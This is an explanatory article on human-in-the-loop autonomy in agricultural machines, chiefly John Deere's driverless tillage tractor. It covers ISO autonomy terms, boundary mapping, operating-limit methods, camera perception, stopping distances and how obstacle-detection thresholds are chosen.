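# Human-in-the-loop autonomy in agricultural and construction machines

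## What operators, supervisors and machines each do

Some tractors, excavators and dump trucks now work with nobody at the controls. A person assigns the machine a job and steps in again only when its software cannot handle a situation. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop autonomy. The American manufacturer John Deere began with tillage, the loosening and turning of soil before planting. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a Deere manager explained that a farmer pulls into a previously mapped field, sets the tillage, adjusts the tool and leaves.

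Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at RDO Equipment, a dealer that sells the Deere system. In the working day they describe, a retired farmer or teacher drives the tillage tractor from nine to five, then goes home. The farmer then climbs into the cab, sets up the work plan and the automatic turns, picks a starting point and gets out. When the farmer is about 150 feet (46 metres) from the tractor, a prompt appears on the farmer's phone. The farmer accepts it, reads a warning and swipes to confirm. The tractor then honks, flashes its lights and starts moving.

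The tractor may run until midnight. If dust blocks the cameras' view, it stops and restarts by itself when the air clears. If an object is in the way, the tractor stops and sends pictures to staff at Blue River, a Deere subsidiary, who can clear it to drive around the object. If the obstacle is a person or a vehicle, the tractor stops until somebody comes back to the field.

One evening in 2025, one of RDO's customers started his tractor running autonomously and went back to the farm. After an hour he saw that it was still running, so he drove into town for his daughter's volleyball game. When he got home, it had worked for three or four hours. That was a good day but not a rare one. By Zima's count, almost half of roughly 70 field days that autumn included five or more hours of autonomous running, though not always in one stretch.

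The driver in the cab used to steer, watch for hazards, adjust the implement (the tool a tractor pulls or carries, such as a plough, planter or sprayer), judge the quality of the work, and decide when to stop, all at once. These five jobs still have to be done when there is no driver. Satellite guidance steers the tractor. A perception system watches for hazards; on Deere's current tractors, it consists of 16 cameras around the cab roof and the processors that interpret their images. The farmer still adjusts the implement, but mostly before work starts.

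Judging the quality of the work is harder from a distance. A driver can look back and see straw clogging a cultivator, while a remote farmer has live video and alerts. *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar article by a Deere technology manager, lists "job-quality" anomalies among the events that trigger an alert. Tillage is an easier job to start with. Zima pointed out that the tool has a fixed width and depth, whereas a planter has far more automation and sensing on its rows.

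Several parties now share the decision to stop the tractor. It stops for things its cameras detect, the farmer can pause it by phone or have it stop at the end of a pass, and the staff who receive the camera images help decide whether it continues.

### Names for the people and the modes

An operator drives or directly controls a machine, from the cab or at a distance. A supervisor oversees a machine that is driving itself, and can stop it or answer its requests. The same farmer may do both in one evening. A handoff is a transfer of control between person and machine, in either direction. A disengagement ends or suspends autonomous work, and either the machine or a person can initiate it. Zima calls such a stop a "demotion". Operating limits are the places, tasks and conditions in which the maker intends the machine to work alone. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

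Other people use these words differently. Dealers tend to call whoever is in charge of the tractor the "operator", whether or not that person is in the cab. The European Union's Machinery Regulation distinguishes a "driver", who is responsible for a machine's movement, from a "supervisor", whose surveillance is remote and "non permanent". Those definitions apply from 20 January 2027, according to CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers. In the final draft of the main international standard, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), a "supervisory system" is the part of the machine that makes decisions based on what the perception system gathers.

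ISO 18497-1:2024 starts from single functions rather than whole machines, where a function is a defined activity such as steering, braking or controlling the implement. It distinguishes manual mode, in which an operator controls the function, from autonomous mode, in which the machine performs it without "operator interaction" (ISO, 2024). It then names the possible combinations of these modes over an operating cycle, which is the complete set of tasks in an operation.

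A machine's functions are partially automated when some run automatically but an operator stays in control for the whole cycle. ISO's example is an implement that holds itself at a height the operator has chosen. Functions are semi-autonomous when the automated ones run in autonomous mode for part of the cycle and an operator controls the machine for some of the other tasks. They are autonomous when the automated ones run in autonomous mode for the whole cycle.

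Under these definitions, the tractor that Deere sells as autonomous is semi-autonomous. It closely matches one of ISO's examples, a cultivating machine that completes a whole field job without operator interaction and that an operator also drives for other field work. Deere's tractor still has a cab, and people still use it. A North Dakota farmer named Braaten, two years into autonomous tillage, told RDO Equipment that apart from the cameras and the autonomy technology, the tractor was just like any other on the farm.

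ISO's definition of operator interaction includes starting or stopping a function and giving the machine information to handle an exception, but not preparing or programming the machine. On a strict reading, a person hundreds of miles away who clears a stopped tractor to drive around a log is interacting as an operator, and the tractor is not in autonomous mode at that moment.

### Why the car industry's levels fit badly

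The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation in cars from 0 to 5. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) reviews this scale before proposing a different one for machines in general. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 automates steering or speed, and level 2 automates both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating limits, but a "fallback-ready user" must respond when the system signals for help. A level 4 system also has operating limits but needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop on its own. A level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a proficient human driver could manage.

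The SAE scale covers only driving. An excavator also moves a boom, and a mistake with the boom can kill someone even when the machine is stationary. Warg and colleagues therefore broaden the scale's "driving task" to an "operational task" that includes such work. Level 5 also has no obvious meaning in a field, because it is defined by what a competent driver can do on a road.

ISO considered the six levels but left them out because farm machines and their functions vary so much that the type and mode of a machine's functions aren't enough to specify accurately what protection it needs. ISO instead gives general design principles and leaves the detailed requirements to standards for particular machines. Under each of its terms, it adds that the term is "not a level or a category of a machine".

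Warg and colleagues replace the SAE scale with four categories: manual operation, assisted operation, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. These suit machines with booms and ploughs better than the SAE levels do, but the farmer's volleyball evening falls between the last two. In supervised automation a person monitors the operation, and the farmer only glanced at his phone now and then. Unsupervised automation requires no human intervention, but if somebody had walked in front of his tractor, it would have stopped and stood in the field until he came back.

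### Driving and working as separate scales

In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) plot the automation of driving on one axis, graded by the SAE levels, and the automation of the work process, such as threshing or seeding, on the other, graded by ISO's terms. The nearer a machine is to the upper right corner, the more automated it is overall. The scheme treats ISO's terms as a ranking, though ISO more or less said they were not one, and Felske and colleagues acknowledge that ISO chose not to build on the SAE levels. The scheme still works well for seeing how machines differ.

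An auto-steered tractor ranks low on both axes. It holds a line across the field while the driver watches and looks after the implement. *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (2021) classes auto-steer as automatic rather than autonomous because it follows fixed rules, cannot choose its own path to a goal, and needs a farmer to start it, monitor it or intervene.

A self-adjusting combine harvester is much further along the work axis. On Deere's newer combines, the operator sets acceptable levels of lost grain, foreign matter and broken grain, and the machine adjusts five settings, including fan and rotor speed, to stay within them, as the Latvian site LASI.LV reports in *"John Deere" paziņo par turpmākiem atjauninājumiem X9 un S7 kombainiem*. The combine can also adjust its forward speed to the height and mass of the crop. An operator still sits in the cab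 and watches where it is going, so it is at most level 2 on the driving axis.

The unattended tillage tractor is close to the reverse of the combine. Inside a mapped field it drives, monitors its surroundings and stops without help, which resembles level 4. It scores high on the work axis if the axis measures whether an operator takes part, because it tills for hours with nobody there. But the combine scores well above it if the axis measures how much the machine senses and corrects, since the tillage tool mostly keeps the settings the farmer gave it.

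| Job | Auto-steered tractor | Self-adjusting combine | Unattended tillage tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Machine, with the driver ready to correct it | Operator or auto-steer | Machine |
| Watching for hazards | Operator | Operator | Perception system |
| Adjusting the implement or settings | Operator | Machine, within the operator's targets | Farmer, mostly beforehand |
| Judging work quality | Operator | Operator sets the standard; machine works to it | Supervisor, from video and alerts |
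| Deciding when to stop | Operator | Operator | Machine, supervisor or remote staff |

### A handoff with nobody in the cab

While moving, a level 3 car can hand control back to a person in the car who must be ready to take over. The tillage tractor has no one aboard, and its supervisor, who may be in another field or in town, could not take the wheel within seconds, however good the alert. The tractor therefore has to handle the first moments of any trouble by itself, which it does by stopping.

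Stopping is a better response in a field than on a road. Car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot go on. Warg and colleagues note that whether the risk is acceptable depends on where the vehicle stands, how often it ends up there and how long it stays. A car that halts in a traffic lane is in a dangerous place, while a tractor that halts halfway across a stubble field is in nobody's way. The tractor can also wait there an hour for its farmer, though it loses working time.

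Farm machinery can also stop within a short distance because it moves slowly, typically at 20 km/h or less (about 5.6 metres a second) according to Felske and colleagues. But the equipment can be very wide, more than 48 metres for a trailed sprayer, which leaves a lot of ground in front of it to watch. When the perception system fails to recognise a real hazard (a missed obstacle), the machine does not stop and the supervisor gets no alert.

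The handoff at the start of the job is equally unhurried. The tractor usually stays still until the farmer has walked clear of it and confirmed twice.

### From satellite steering to driverless planting

Satellite steering spread through farming over roughly two decades before anyone sold a tractor that could work without a driver. Staff at RDO Equipment (2025), looking back some 30 years, recalled several generations of displays and receivers. Each generation automated a little more of the steering and left the driver to keep watch.

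Deere worked on enabling the machine to watch its surroundings. It bought the start-up Blue River Technology in 2017 and a second, Bear Flag Robotics, in 2021. Product manager Joe Liefer said the company became "really serious" about autonomy in 2019. In January 2022 it showed an 8R tractor with a chisel plough and six pairs of stereo cameras. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy* (2022) describes the tractor and includes an interview with Liefer. Deere said the tractor was ready for large-scale production and could prepare more than 325 acres (130 hectares) in 24 hours. But Liefer described the release that followed as limited, with one autonomous tractor per field, and said the tractor was not yet available for mass production.

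Three years later, John Deere (2025) announced a 16-camera tillage kit, due that autumn, that owners could add to tractors from the 2020 model year onward. According to Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025), the 2025 season was the first in which many farmers could see such tillage at scale. That scale was still modest. Zima told Kramer that RDO had seven customers running the system by that autumn, and that the year's autonomous work came to 13,000 acres (5,300 hectares). Deere opened general orders in 47 states on 3 November 2025.

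Other suppliers were selling by then or soon after. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) announces an industry prize for a kit that lets existing tractors till without a driver. In Florida, U.S. Sugar put five unmanned Deere tractors to work around the clock, using control equipment from Autonomous Solutions, a Utah company. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that one person at a command station will oversee several at once. A study by the technology firm Hexagon, covered in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*, suggests that hybrid machines are a likelier next step than completely driverless farms. A person would drive the tractor to the field and then switch it to autonomous work.

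Planting, the harder job that Zima had in mind, followed in 2026. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiles Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, who turned to autonomy after drought forced him to cut costs. He now plants 2,000 acres (about 810 hectares) with a driverless retrofit kit, a smaller tractor and an eight-row planter.

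## Starting a job: what the person decides before the machine works alone

John Deere tells farmers that putting its autonomous tractor to work is fast and easy once they have finished their "preseason prep work". That preparation includes making a map of the field's edge, which the tractor needs. Somebody has to drive around the field to make it, and this takes some care.

### Driving the boundary

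The driver uses a tractor or small utility vehicle with a satellite receiver. Zima told Kramer that satellite mapping has limited accuracy, whereas a person who has driven the line knows that it doesn't run over a fence post.

Koenig Equipment's *How to Fulfill Autonomy Boundary Requirements*, a guide from another Deere dealer, explains how to record the boundary. The receiver needs a correction signal that makes its position repeatable to less than an inch (2.5 cm). The driver enters the receiver's exact position on the vehicle, because a wrong measurement shifts the whole line. The driver then follows the edge at a steady speed and returns to the starting point to close the loop. On newer software, the display colours each stretch of the line to show whether it is good enough for autonomy. Gaps, overlaps and sharp spikes fail the check, and the driver has to record those stretches again.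 If the boundary as a whole fails, the tractor will not run autonomously in that field.

The boundary defines where the tractor may go, but driving along the edge of the field doesn't show what is in the middle or what someone may leave there later.

ISO calls the area inside such a line an autonomous operating zone. The part of its farm-machinery standard with that title, ISO 18497-3:2024, gives design principles for the systems that prevent a machine from leaving the zone unintentionally, with headings for boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. The zone itself is "not within the scope", so the standard does not specify where a zone may lie, or whether its edge should be a hedge, a fence or a line in software. It does give manufacturers guidance on what to tell users about safe working practices and the risks that remain.

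In a 2022 draft of the same part, ISO treated the zone as one way to reduce the risk of hitting obstacles, and called for a risk assessment of each use to identify the significant hazards. The zone can reduce that risk only for obstacles outside it. Unlike an exclusion zone, it confines the machine rather than keeping people out. Someone walking across the field cannot see the boundary, because it appears only on a display.

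ISO 18497-3 also does not cover public roads. This gap matters little for Deere's tractor at present, because a person still drives it between fields.

### From the cab to the phone

Deere's AutoPath software can use the boundary to generate the lines the tractor will follow. Deere built its autonomy on this and other tools farmers already used, including automatic turns and the phone app (John Deere, 2025).

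In the cab, the farmer sets the work plan, the turns, the starting point, the tillage tool and the control of its sections. In January 2026, Zima listed only five compatible types of tool, all made by Deere. The farmer can also ride along.

By now the farmer has fixed the route, how the tractor turns at the end of each pass, and the tillage tool. Tillage depth and speed are among the settings the farmer can still adjust by phone while the tractor works, according to *John Deere 8R and 9R Go Fully Autonomous* (2025), a video on Farms.com.

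The person's remaining decision is when to start the tractor. The 150-foot walk before the phone prompt presumably keeps that person out of the tractor's path, and the warning and the swipe make an accidental start unlikely. The honking and flashing lights give anyone else nearby a chance to move. According to John Deere, the tractor also scans for obstacles and signals "all clear" if it finds none.

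That scan covers only what the cameras can see from the starting point, which is a small part of a large or rolling field. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2024) covers start-up, visible and audible alarms, and general principles for machine design.

The farmer keeps some control of the route after the job starts. Zima described a "go-to point", such as the field entrance, where the farmer can send the tractor when it finishes, or in half an hour to meet a fuel delivery.

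### Making the field suit the machine

In the first year, RDO's staff made their boundaries as exact as they could, but the system handled the irregular shapes badly, so they began to simplify them. Their rule of thumb now is that the farmer should leave a corner or strip outside the boundary if it would take fewer than about four passes. A person tills it later, along with the headlands, the areas at the ends of a field where machines turn.

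John Deere's rules for automatic turns help explain why irregular corners cause trouble. According to the instructions for one of its displays, the software can generate a turn between AutoPath lines only if the next line is within 45 degrees of the current one and both lines meet a headland boundary. Nearly every pass in a square field meets both conditions, but passes in a wedge of land beside a creek may not.

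Tillage raises dust, and a tailwind carries it ahead of the tractor. According to Zima, the tractor stops when about 70% of the cameras' view is covered, so a tailwind can make it stop and start all the way down the field. The farmer then has to choose a different heading or drive the tractor themselves that day.

Loose debris is the other problem, because the tractor may stop for material that blows across its path. Reichenberger reports in *Deere's Autonomous Tillage Still a Work in Progress* that farmers now set their boundaries so that the tractor works directly into or with the wind. But he also quotes Jahmy Hindman, Deere's chief technology officer, who spoke of lines at "some angle to the wind". The two accounts don't agree, and neither quite fits Zima's warning about tailwinds. Perhaps no heading solves both problems, since a tractor that works up and down a field into the wind on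 one pass has the wind behind it on the next.

Some land is poorly suited to autonomous work however the farmer draws the lines. Zima mentioned potholes, swamps and shelter belts, the rows of trees that farmers plant as windbreaks. The tractor has difficulty getting around a shelter belt to the next piece of ground, so a person has to move it. His test is whether the farmer can leave the machine for at least two hours. Hindman said that small fields pose a similar problem because every move between them needs a driver, which reduces the labour that autonomy saves. That is one reason Deere started in North America.

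These adjustments shift work back to the person. Somebody has to till each corner left outside the boundary on another day, so the hours a tractor runs alone overstate how much work the farm has saved. Hindman said the number of farms using the system "would round up to 100", and that the farmers were learning to adapt their farms to autonomy.

### How engineers write the limits down

Besides the boundary of the work area, operating limits have to cover the weather, the slope, the crop, the implement and whatever else may be in the field. Felske and colleagues, two of whom work for a subsidiary of the German machinery maker CLAAS, propose a method for writing these limits for farm machines.

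They start from a car-industry scheme called ASAM OpenODD. Under that scheme the manufacturer has to define the operating limits, and the user is responsible for keeping the vehicle within them. Felske and colleagues sort the limits for a farm machine into four categories:

- **Process** is the farm work and the changes it makes.
- **Scenery** is the fixed surroundings, which people could alter with some effort.
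- **Environment** covers the weather, time of day, network signal and dust.
- **Dynamic objects** are people, animals, vehicles and anything else that may move.

The process category is new, and farming needs it because a farm machine changes the place it works in. Felske and colleagues record each change as a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, when a cutter bar meets the crop, the crop's height may drop from 70 cm to 20 cm.

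Engineers then need scenes to check the limits against. The framework describes each scene in seven layers. Six are slightly changed from PEGASUS, a method for testing automated cars, and the seventh adds the farm work.

| Layer | What it describes | Example from the wheat-harvest scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape, layout and state of the field | Grain too damp to cut |
| 2 | Infrastructure | A road along the field's edge |
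| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | A large fallen tree |
| 4 | Objects, including people | Spectators at the edge of the field |
| 5 | Weather, light and similar conditions | Fog |
| 6 | Digital information | A planned route with its tasks |
| 7 | The farm work and the lasting changes it makes | A combine turning standing wheat into stubble |

No list can mention everything, so the engineers also need a rule for whatever they leave out. A *permissive* entry includes anything they have not named, while a *restrictive* entry excludes it. If "tractor" is permissive, tractors of any size fall within the limits. If it is restrictive, only the listed tractors do, so an empty list excludes all tractors.

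Felske and colleagues recommend a mixture of the two. The limits as a whole are restrictive, so any subject the engineers don't mention is excluded. Once they name a subject, everything under it is allowed until they narrow it. This makes some oversights much safer than others. If the engineers forget to mention animals, the machine isn't approved to work near them, but if they write "fields in Europe" and forget to mention slopes, they have approved the machine for steep Alpine fields.

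### Checking the limits against scenes

The check is meant to catch that second kind of oversight. If a scene falls outside the limits, the engineers correct either the scene or the limits. If no scene tests some part of the limits, they write more scenes or, if the machine could not handle those conditions, remove that part.

Felske and colleagues show this first on an imaginary tillage tractor. At first, it may work day and night anywhere in Europe, in stubble up to 15 cm high, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling. It must also detect people. They add a maximum slope of 10% after considering a scene in the Austrian foothills, and exclude snow-covered and frozen ground after considering a snow-covered field with no snow falling. For dense fog in Denmark, they set a minimum visibility of 50 metres. By the end, they have restricted the tractor to Germany and to a single cultivator model.

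One of their changes shows the weakness of written limits. A scene contains a very tall person, whom the imagined software might mistake for a tree, so they change the limits to exclude people two metres or taller. The limits are now consistent with the software, but nobody will measure the people who walk past a field. The machine would still meet people that tall, and would then be operating outside its limits with no sign of it.

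The check ends when nobody can think of another scenario that would change the limits, so the quality of the limits depends on how well the engineers imagine what could go wrong.

### The wheat harvest

Harvesting is harder to automate because standing crop can hide a person in front of the machine. Felske and colleagues begin with a combine that harvests wheat by itself, day and night, and shuts down its autonomous function only in heavy rain or dense fog. Trained people cut the headland first, which gives the combine a clear edge to detect. While the combine works, people may drive other machines in the same field to carry grain away or to sow the next crop straight into the stubble. Anyone in the field must be inside a machine. The combine's supervisor is responsible for coordinating the other machines.

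Felske and colleagues then use six scenes to find what this description missed. The combine could be in New Zealand or Portugal, but no certificate covers machines worldwide, so they limit its use to Portugal. They also allow only winter wheat and set a maximum slope. A tractor cultivating nearby raises dust that blocks the view much as fog does, so they exclude dense dust as well.

Felske and colleagues conclude that the rule about people is unworkable, because nobody can effectively keep people out of a field in normal working conditions. In one scene, a pedestrian with a dog crosses the far side of the field, and in another, spectators gather at the edge, some with umbrellas. The operating limits therefore cover people, including those carrying things, and the combine must be able to deal with them. This is more realistic than the height limit in the tillage case, but it requires a far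 more capable perception system.

They handle the other machines by setting a minimum distance from the combine, so the software doesn't have to predict where those machines will go. The supervisor still has to coordinate them, and in practice that would mean making sure their drivers keep the distance. That may be awkward, since a grain cart usually pulls up close beside a combine to take its load. The job is also very different from watching a lone tillage tractor by phone, because a supervisor directing two or three other drivers could hardly leave the field.

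The last two limits to add, maximum humidity and maximum grain moisture, concern the crop rather than safety. Damp air can stop a harvest, and grain that is too moist in the early morning can keep it from starting. Felske and colleagues use letters instead of numbers for both maximums, as well as for the slope and the minimum distance. They call both their cases highly simplified and expect the limits for a real machine to be far more complex.

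### When conditions change during the job

Limits set before a job can account for changes caused by the work itself, because those changes have a known trigger. Weather and passers-by are harder to plan for. Engineers can decide in advance that a machine must stop when visibility falls below 50 metres, but someone or something has to detect the drop during the job.

Dust on the cameras is easy to handle because Deere's tractor can detect it and stop by itself. Enforcing a humidity limit requires a sensor or a person who watches the weather. Keeping the minimum distance in the wheat harvest requires a supervisor who knows where every driver is. A farmer can change the tillage depth by phone when the soil gets harder, but first has to find out that it has.

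Boundaries go out of date when the field inside them changes. A line that somebody recorded by driving it in spring is just as accurate in autumn, but by then there may be a trailer or a stack of bales inside it. Nothing in the sequence that Zima described requires the farmer to look over the whole field before swiping to start.

The working day that he and Kramer described is a partial remedy. A hired driver who has tilled the same field until five o'clock has seen much of it that day and can warn the farmer about anything unusual before going home. When a tractor starts alone in a field nobody has worked that day, there is no driver to give that warning, so its cameras have to detect anything that has appeared since someone last looked.

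## How the machine makes routine decisions and chooses when to stop

Satellite guidance steers Deere's tillage tractor, so the perception system's software only has to determine whether the ground ahead is clear. It checks several times a second, and the tractor stops if the ground isn't clear.

### From camera image to brakes

Mobility Engineering Tech's *CES 2025* describes the second generation of this system. Four pods on the cab roof hold 16 cameras, which provide a 360-degree view around the tractor and feed two processors built on Nvidia's Orin chips. The cameras have a range of at least 25 metres, and the tractor can work autonomously at up to 12 mph (19 km/h).

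Each cycle starts with a set of images from high-dynamic-range cameras, which keep detail in both glare and shadow. A neural network then sorts the pixels into classes. In *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, Miller's account of the first-generation tractor, Deere's Joe Liefer gives ground, dirt, sky and tree as examples. The network applies patterns learned from labelled images, and Deere then had about 500,000 of these in a library of 500 million. Classification took about 100 milliseconds and ran on the tractor itself, so it didn't depend on a phone signal.

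The software also needs to know how far away an object is. Two cameras a known distance apart record the same fence post at slightly different positions in their images, and the shift is larger when the post is nearer. For two parallel cameras, the distance is Z = fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. A small error in the shift has little effect on the calculated distance close up, but the effect grows with the square of the distance. With the same gap between the cameras, the distance error at 24 metres is 2.25 times the error at 16 metres. A wider gap reduces it.

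Those were roughly the ranges of Deere's two generations, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025). The first used rigid pairs of cameras. Moving them farther apart would have made it harder to hold their angles steady on a vibrating tractor. In the second generation, the views of several cameras overlap, and the software recalculates each camera's position and angle for every frame.

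Finally, if the software finds an obstacle in front of the tractor, the vision processor sends a stop request, and the tractor's own controls carry it out.

### Why the orchard tractor also has lidar

Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. Deere left it off the tillage tractor mainly to reduce cost and speed up adoption. Willy Pell, the head of Blue River, told Mobility Engineering Tech that if cameras alone can do the job, it is much easier to get the system out of the factory.

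Deere's orchard tractor uses lidar because cameras alone are not enough in an orchard. The tractor sprays fruit and nut trees at 2.5 mph (4 km/h) under a dense canopy, where satellite positioning is less accurate, so it can't just follow a planned line. Lidar locates the trees on either side, and the software adjusts the path as the tractor moves. Lidar's depth measurements also help the software distinguish obstacles from the surrounding branches. Deere mounted the sensors in three pods, low enough to clear those branches. The front pod has one lidar and three cameras, and each side pod has one lidar and two cameras.

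Lidar can miss obstacles too. Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, worked with Grillon, a two-tonne weeding rover three metres wide. Its lidar is mounted 80 cm above the ground because at a lower height the crop would trigger stops. The beam therefore passes over anything shorter, including a person lying in the rapeseed.

One camera system was trained on 5,400 images of rapeseed with no obstacles in them. Its network learns to reconstruct a normal scene from the current frame and a short memory of earlier ones. Wherever the reconstruction is poor, the software flags a possible obstacle. Nobody has to list the possible obstacles in advance, which is useful in a field, where they may include unexpected objects such as a tarpaulin or an irrigation hose.

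The larger version of the network had an AUROC of 0.973 in rapeseed, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen image with an obstacle a higher score than one without 97.3% of the time. In corn, which was not in its training data, the AUROC fell to 0.880. PatchCore, a method from factory inspection, had AUROCs of 0.977 in rapeseed and 0.917 in corn. What a network learns to treat as normal may therefore be too narrow for a farm that grows more than one crop.

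### Decisions about the work itself

Many of a farm machine's routine decisions have nothing to do with obstacles. John Deere (2026) lists the five settings that its combines adjust to stay within the operator's limits for grain loss and quality:

- the speed of the rotor that threshes the crop
- the gap between the rotor and the concave, a curved grate
- the speed of the fan
- the openings of two screens, the chaffer and the sieve

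The starting values depend on the combine model, the crop and the location. The settings involve trade-offs, since a stronger fan removes more chaff but also blows out more grain.

The combine calculates its forward speed separately, using satellite scans from before the harvest and cab cameras that measure the crop just ahead. Operators used to switch this feature off at waterways, ditches and terraces, so John Deere (2025) added such terrain to the calculation. The same update slows the combine in patches of weeds, which can clog it or wrap around its moving parts. How much it slows depends on the density of the weeds and on a sensitivity that the operator sets.

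Until the 2027 models, the speed and settings features ran independently, although driving faster also changes how much grain the machine loses. Deere's figures for the benefit are unclear. A marketing manager credited the two features together with productivity gains of 20% or better, while a Deere specialist told AgriNews that the speed feature alone gave 20%.

Some implements control the tractor. Carbon Robotics, an American company, makes a laser weeder and a kit that lets the tractor pulling it drive itself. The kit sets the tractor's speed based on the type, size and density of the weeds, presumably because a thick patch needs more laser time per metre. According to the company's announcement in Precision Farming Dealer, the tractor covers up to 20% more ground this way than with a person driving.

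Deere's hands-free baling works in a similar way, though with somebody still in the cab. The tractor follows the windrow (a row of cut material on the ground), weaves from side to side to fill the bale evenly, and turns at the end of the field. When the bale reaches full size, the automation stops the tractor, then wraps and ejects the bale (John Deere, 2025). If crop plugs the baler, another feature, announced in September 2025, stops the tractor and disconnects the shaft that powers the baler (John Deere, 2025). According to High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces hands-free baling solution for improved productivity*, the complete package is for cornstalks and straw.

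In Deere's tests, baling this way cut steering and control inputs by up to 76%. It also produced 8.4% more bales an hour and 4.4% more tons per gallon of fuel, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere goes hands-free with automatic baling capability* (2026). A Deere manager attributed the extra bales largely to higher bale density but, as she also said, denser bales should mean fewer bales from the same field, so her explanation fits the fuel figure better.

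A mistake in any of these decisions wastes grain, fuel or time, and the farmer can choose how much waste to accept. A full bale is also easy to plan for, because the baler measures it as it grows. But an obstacle may come into range suddenly, leaving only a few seconds to respond.

### Stopping distance

A tractor keeps moving while its software processes the images, and then needs more distance to brake. If v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate at which they slow it, the total stopping distance is

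d = vt + v²/2a

At 12 mph, or 5.36 metres a second, the tractor travels 2.7 metres during a 0.5-second delay. Braking at an assumed 2 m/s² takes another 7.2 metres, so the tractor stops in about 9.9 metres. Wet or sloping ground could make the stopping distance much longer; at 1 m/s², it would be about 17 metres.

The same formula gives the longest time the tractor can wait before braking. Braking takes 7.2 of the 25 metres in view, which leaves 17.8 metres, or about 3.3 seconds at top speed. Without an automatic stop, a person elsewhere would always have to receive the image over a mobile or satellite link, understand it and reply within that time to prevent a collision. Deere told Miller that its remote staff could resolve a problem within seconds, but nobody could rely on them to respond in time. The tractor therefore stops first, and a person looks at the image afterwards.

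The second generation's longer range did little to increase this margin, because Deere used almost all the extra range for speed. Pell said the company needed to see further so that it could go faster. Vision Systems Design reports that the longer range allowed tractors to drive 40% faster, which puts the earlier top speed at about 3.8 metres a second. With a range of 16 metres and the same assumed braking, the earlier tractor could still stop in time after a delay of up to 3.2 seconds.

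Biardeau and colleagues give a full breakdown of the delay on a real but much slower machine, a rover. The total was 291 milliseconds with a small version of the network and 341 with a large one. The network itself took only 14 or 64 milliseconds of that, while getting an image from the camera took 100 and transferring data took 70. They calculated stopping distances of 0.57 and 0.63 metres at 1.2 metres a second. The smaller network shortens the stopping distance by only 6 cm and is less accurate, so the rest of the electronics is a better place to look for time savings.

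### Choosing the threshold

The network scores each image, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the tractor stops. Lowering this threshold reduces missed obstacles but causes more false stops (stops for something harmless).

If only property is at stake, the best threshold depends on two costs. Suppose the probability of a real obstacle is p. Stopping is a waste if nothing is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop, where C_stop is the cost of a needless stop. Carrying on does damage if something is there, so its expected cost is p × C_hit. The tractor should stop when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

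p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

For example, if a needless stop costs $10 in lost time and a collision with a trailer costs $10,000, the tractor should stop whenever the probability of a collision is above roughly 0.1%. If the tractor stops at midnight and stands idle until morning, a needless stop might cost $500. The threshold then rises to almost 5%, and on cost alone the tractor should drive on through risks that it would have stopped for in the afternoon. Getting a stopped tractor moving again quickly reduces the cost of needless stops, so the tractor can use a more cautious threshold.

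This calculation shouldn't be used to set the acceptable risk to people. It would require putting a price on a life, and it would let a manufacturer accept more danger to a passer-by whenever stops became more expensive. The farmer benefits from uninterrupted work, while the passer-by bears the risk without having a say in it. The formula is also least reliable when a hit would do the most harm, because a very large C_hit makes the threshold tiny, and no network's estimate of a one-in-a-million probability is accurate enough to use.

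A separate safety requirement avoids this. Engineers can first set a maximum rate of missed people, for example one in so many encounters, and rule out every threshold that exceeds it, then use costs to choose among the rest. The requirement has to cover the direction people approach from as well as how well the software recognises them. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) considers a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. The riskiest case was a person approaching from the side while the robot moved from one row to the next. For that case, the requirement should limit the probability that the robot fails to detect the person in time to act.

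### Birds, dust and blowing debris

Even a very accurate system makes mistakes when it checks many images. A tractor that checks ten images a second checks 360,000 in a ten-hour day. One false alarm per 100,000 images would produce 3.6 false stops a day. If a real obstacle turned up only once in ten days, 36 of every 37 stops would be false.

Engineers can reduce that number by requiring several alarms in a row. At 12 mph, the tractor travels about a metre further if it waits for three images instead of one, and the 25-metre range leaves room for that. This filters out a flicker in a single frame, but not a shadow on the ground that triggers every image until the tractor has passed it. Missed obstacles also tend to repeat, because something that hides a person in one image will probably hide that person in the next.

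Deere had not planned for birds, and Miller reports that the first tractors stopped for them while the birds stayed where they were. At night the lights attracted insects, and Pell recalled that a moth could stop the machine. Deere created a class for birds called "floaters", which the tractor may drive towards on the assumption that they will fly away. This removes a common cause of false stops, but if the network puts a real hazard in that class, the tractor will keep going.

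Dust can cause either kind of error. A thick cloud can block the cameras and stop the tractor when the ground ahead is clear, and a thinner one can blur or hide a person. The dust may also come from another machine, as in a wheat-harvest scene by Felske and colleagues in which a tractor raises a dense cloud near the combine. The tractor should stop when its cameras can't give a usable view, even if the path turns out to be clear.

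Blowing debris is hard to tell from an animal because both can move, and size alone doesn't separate them either. A Deere technology manager, writing in TechRadar, named this as one of the basic problems of farm autonomy. Miller gives another example, in which the network can't tell a shadow the tractor could cross from a ditch it couldn't.

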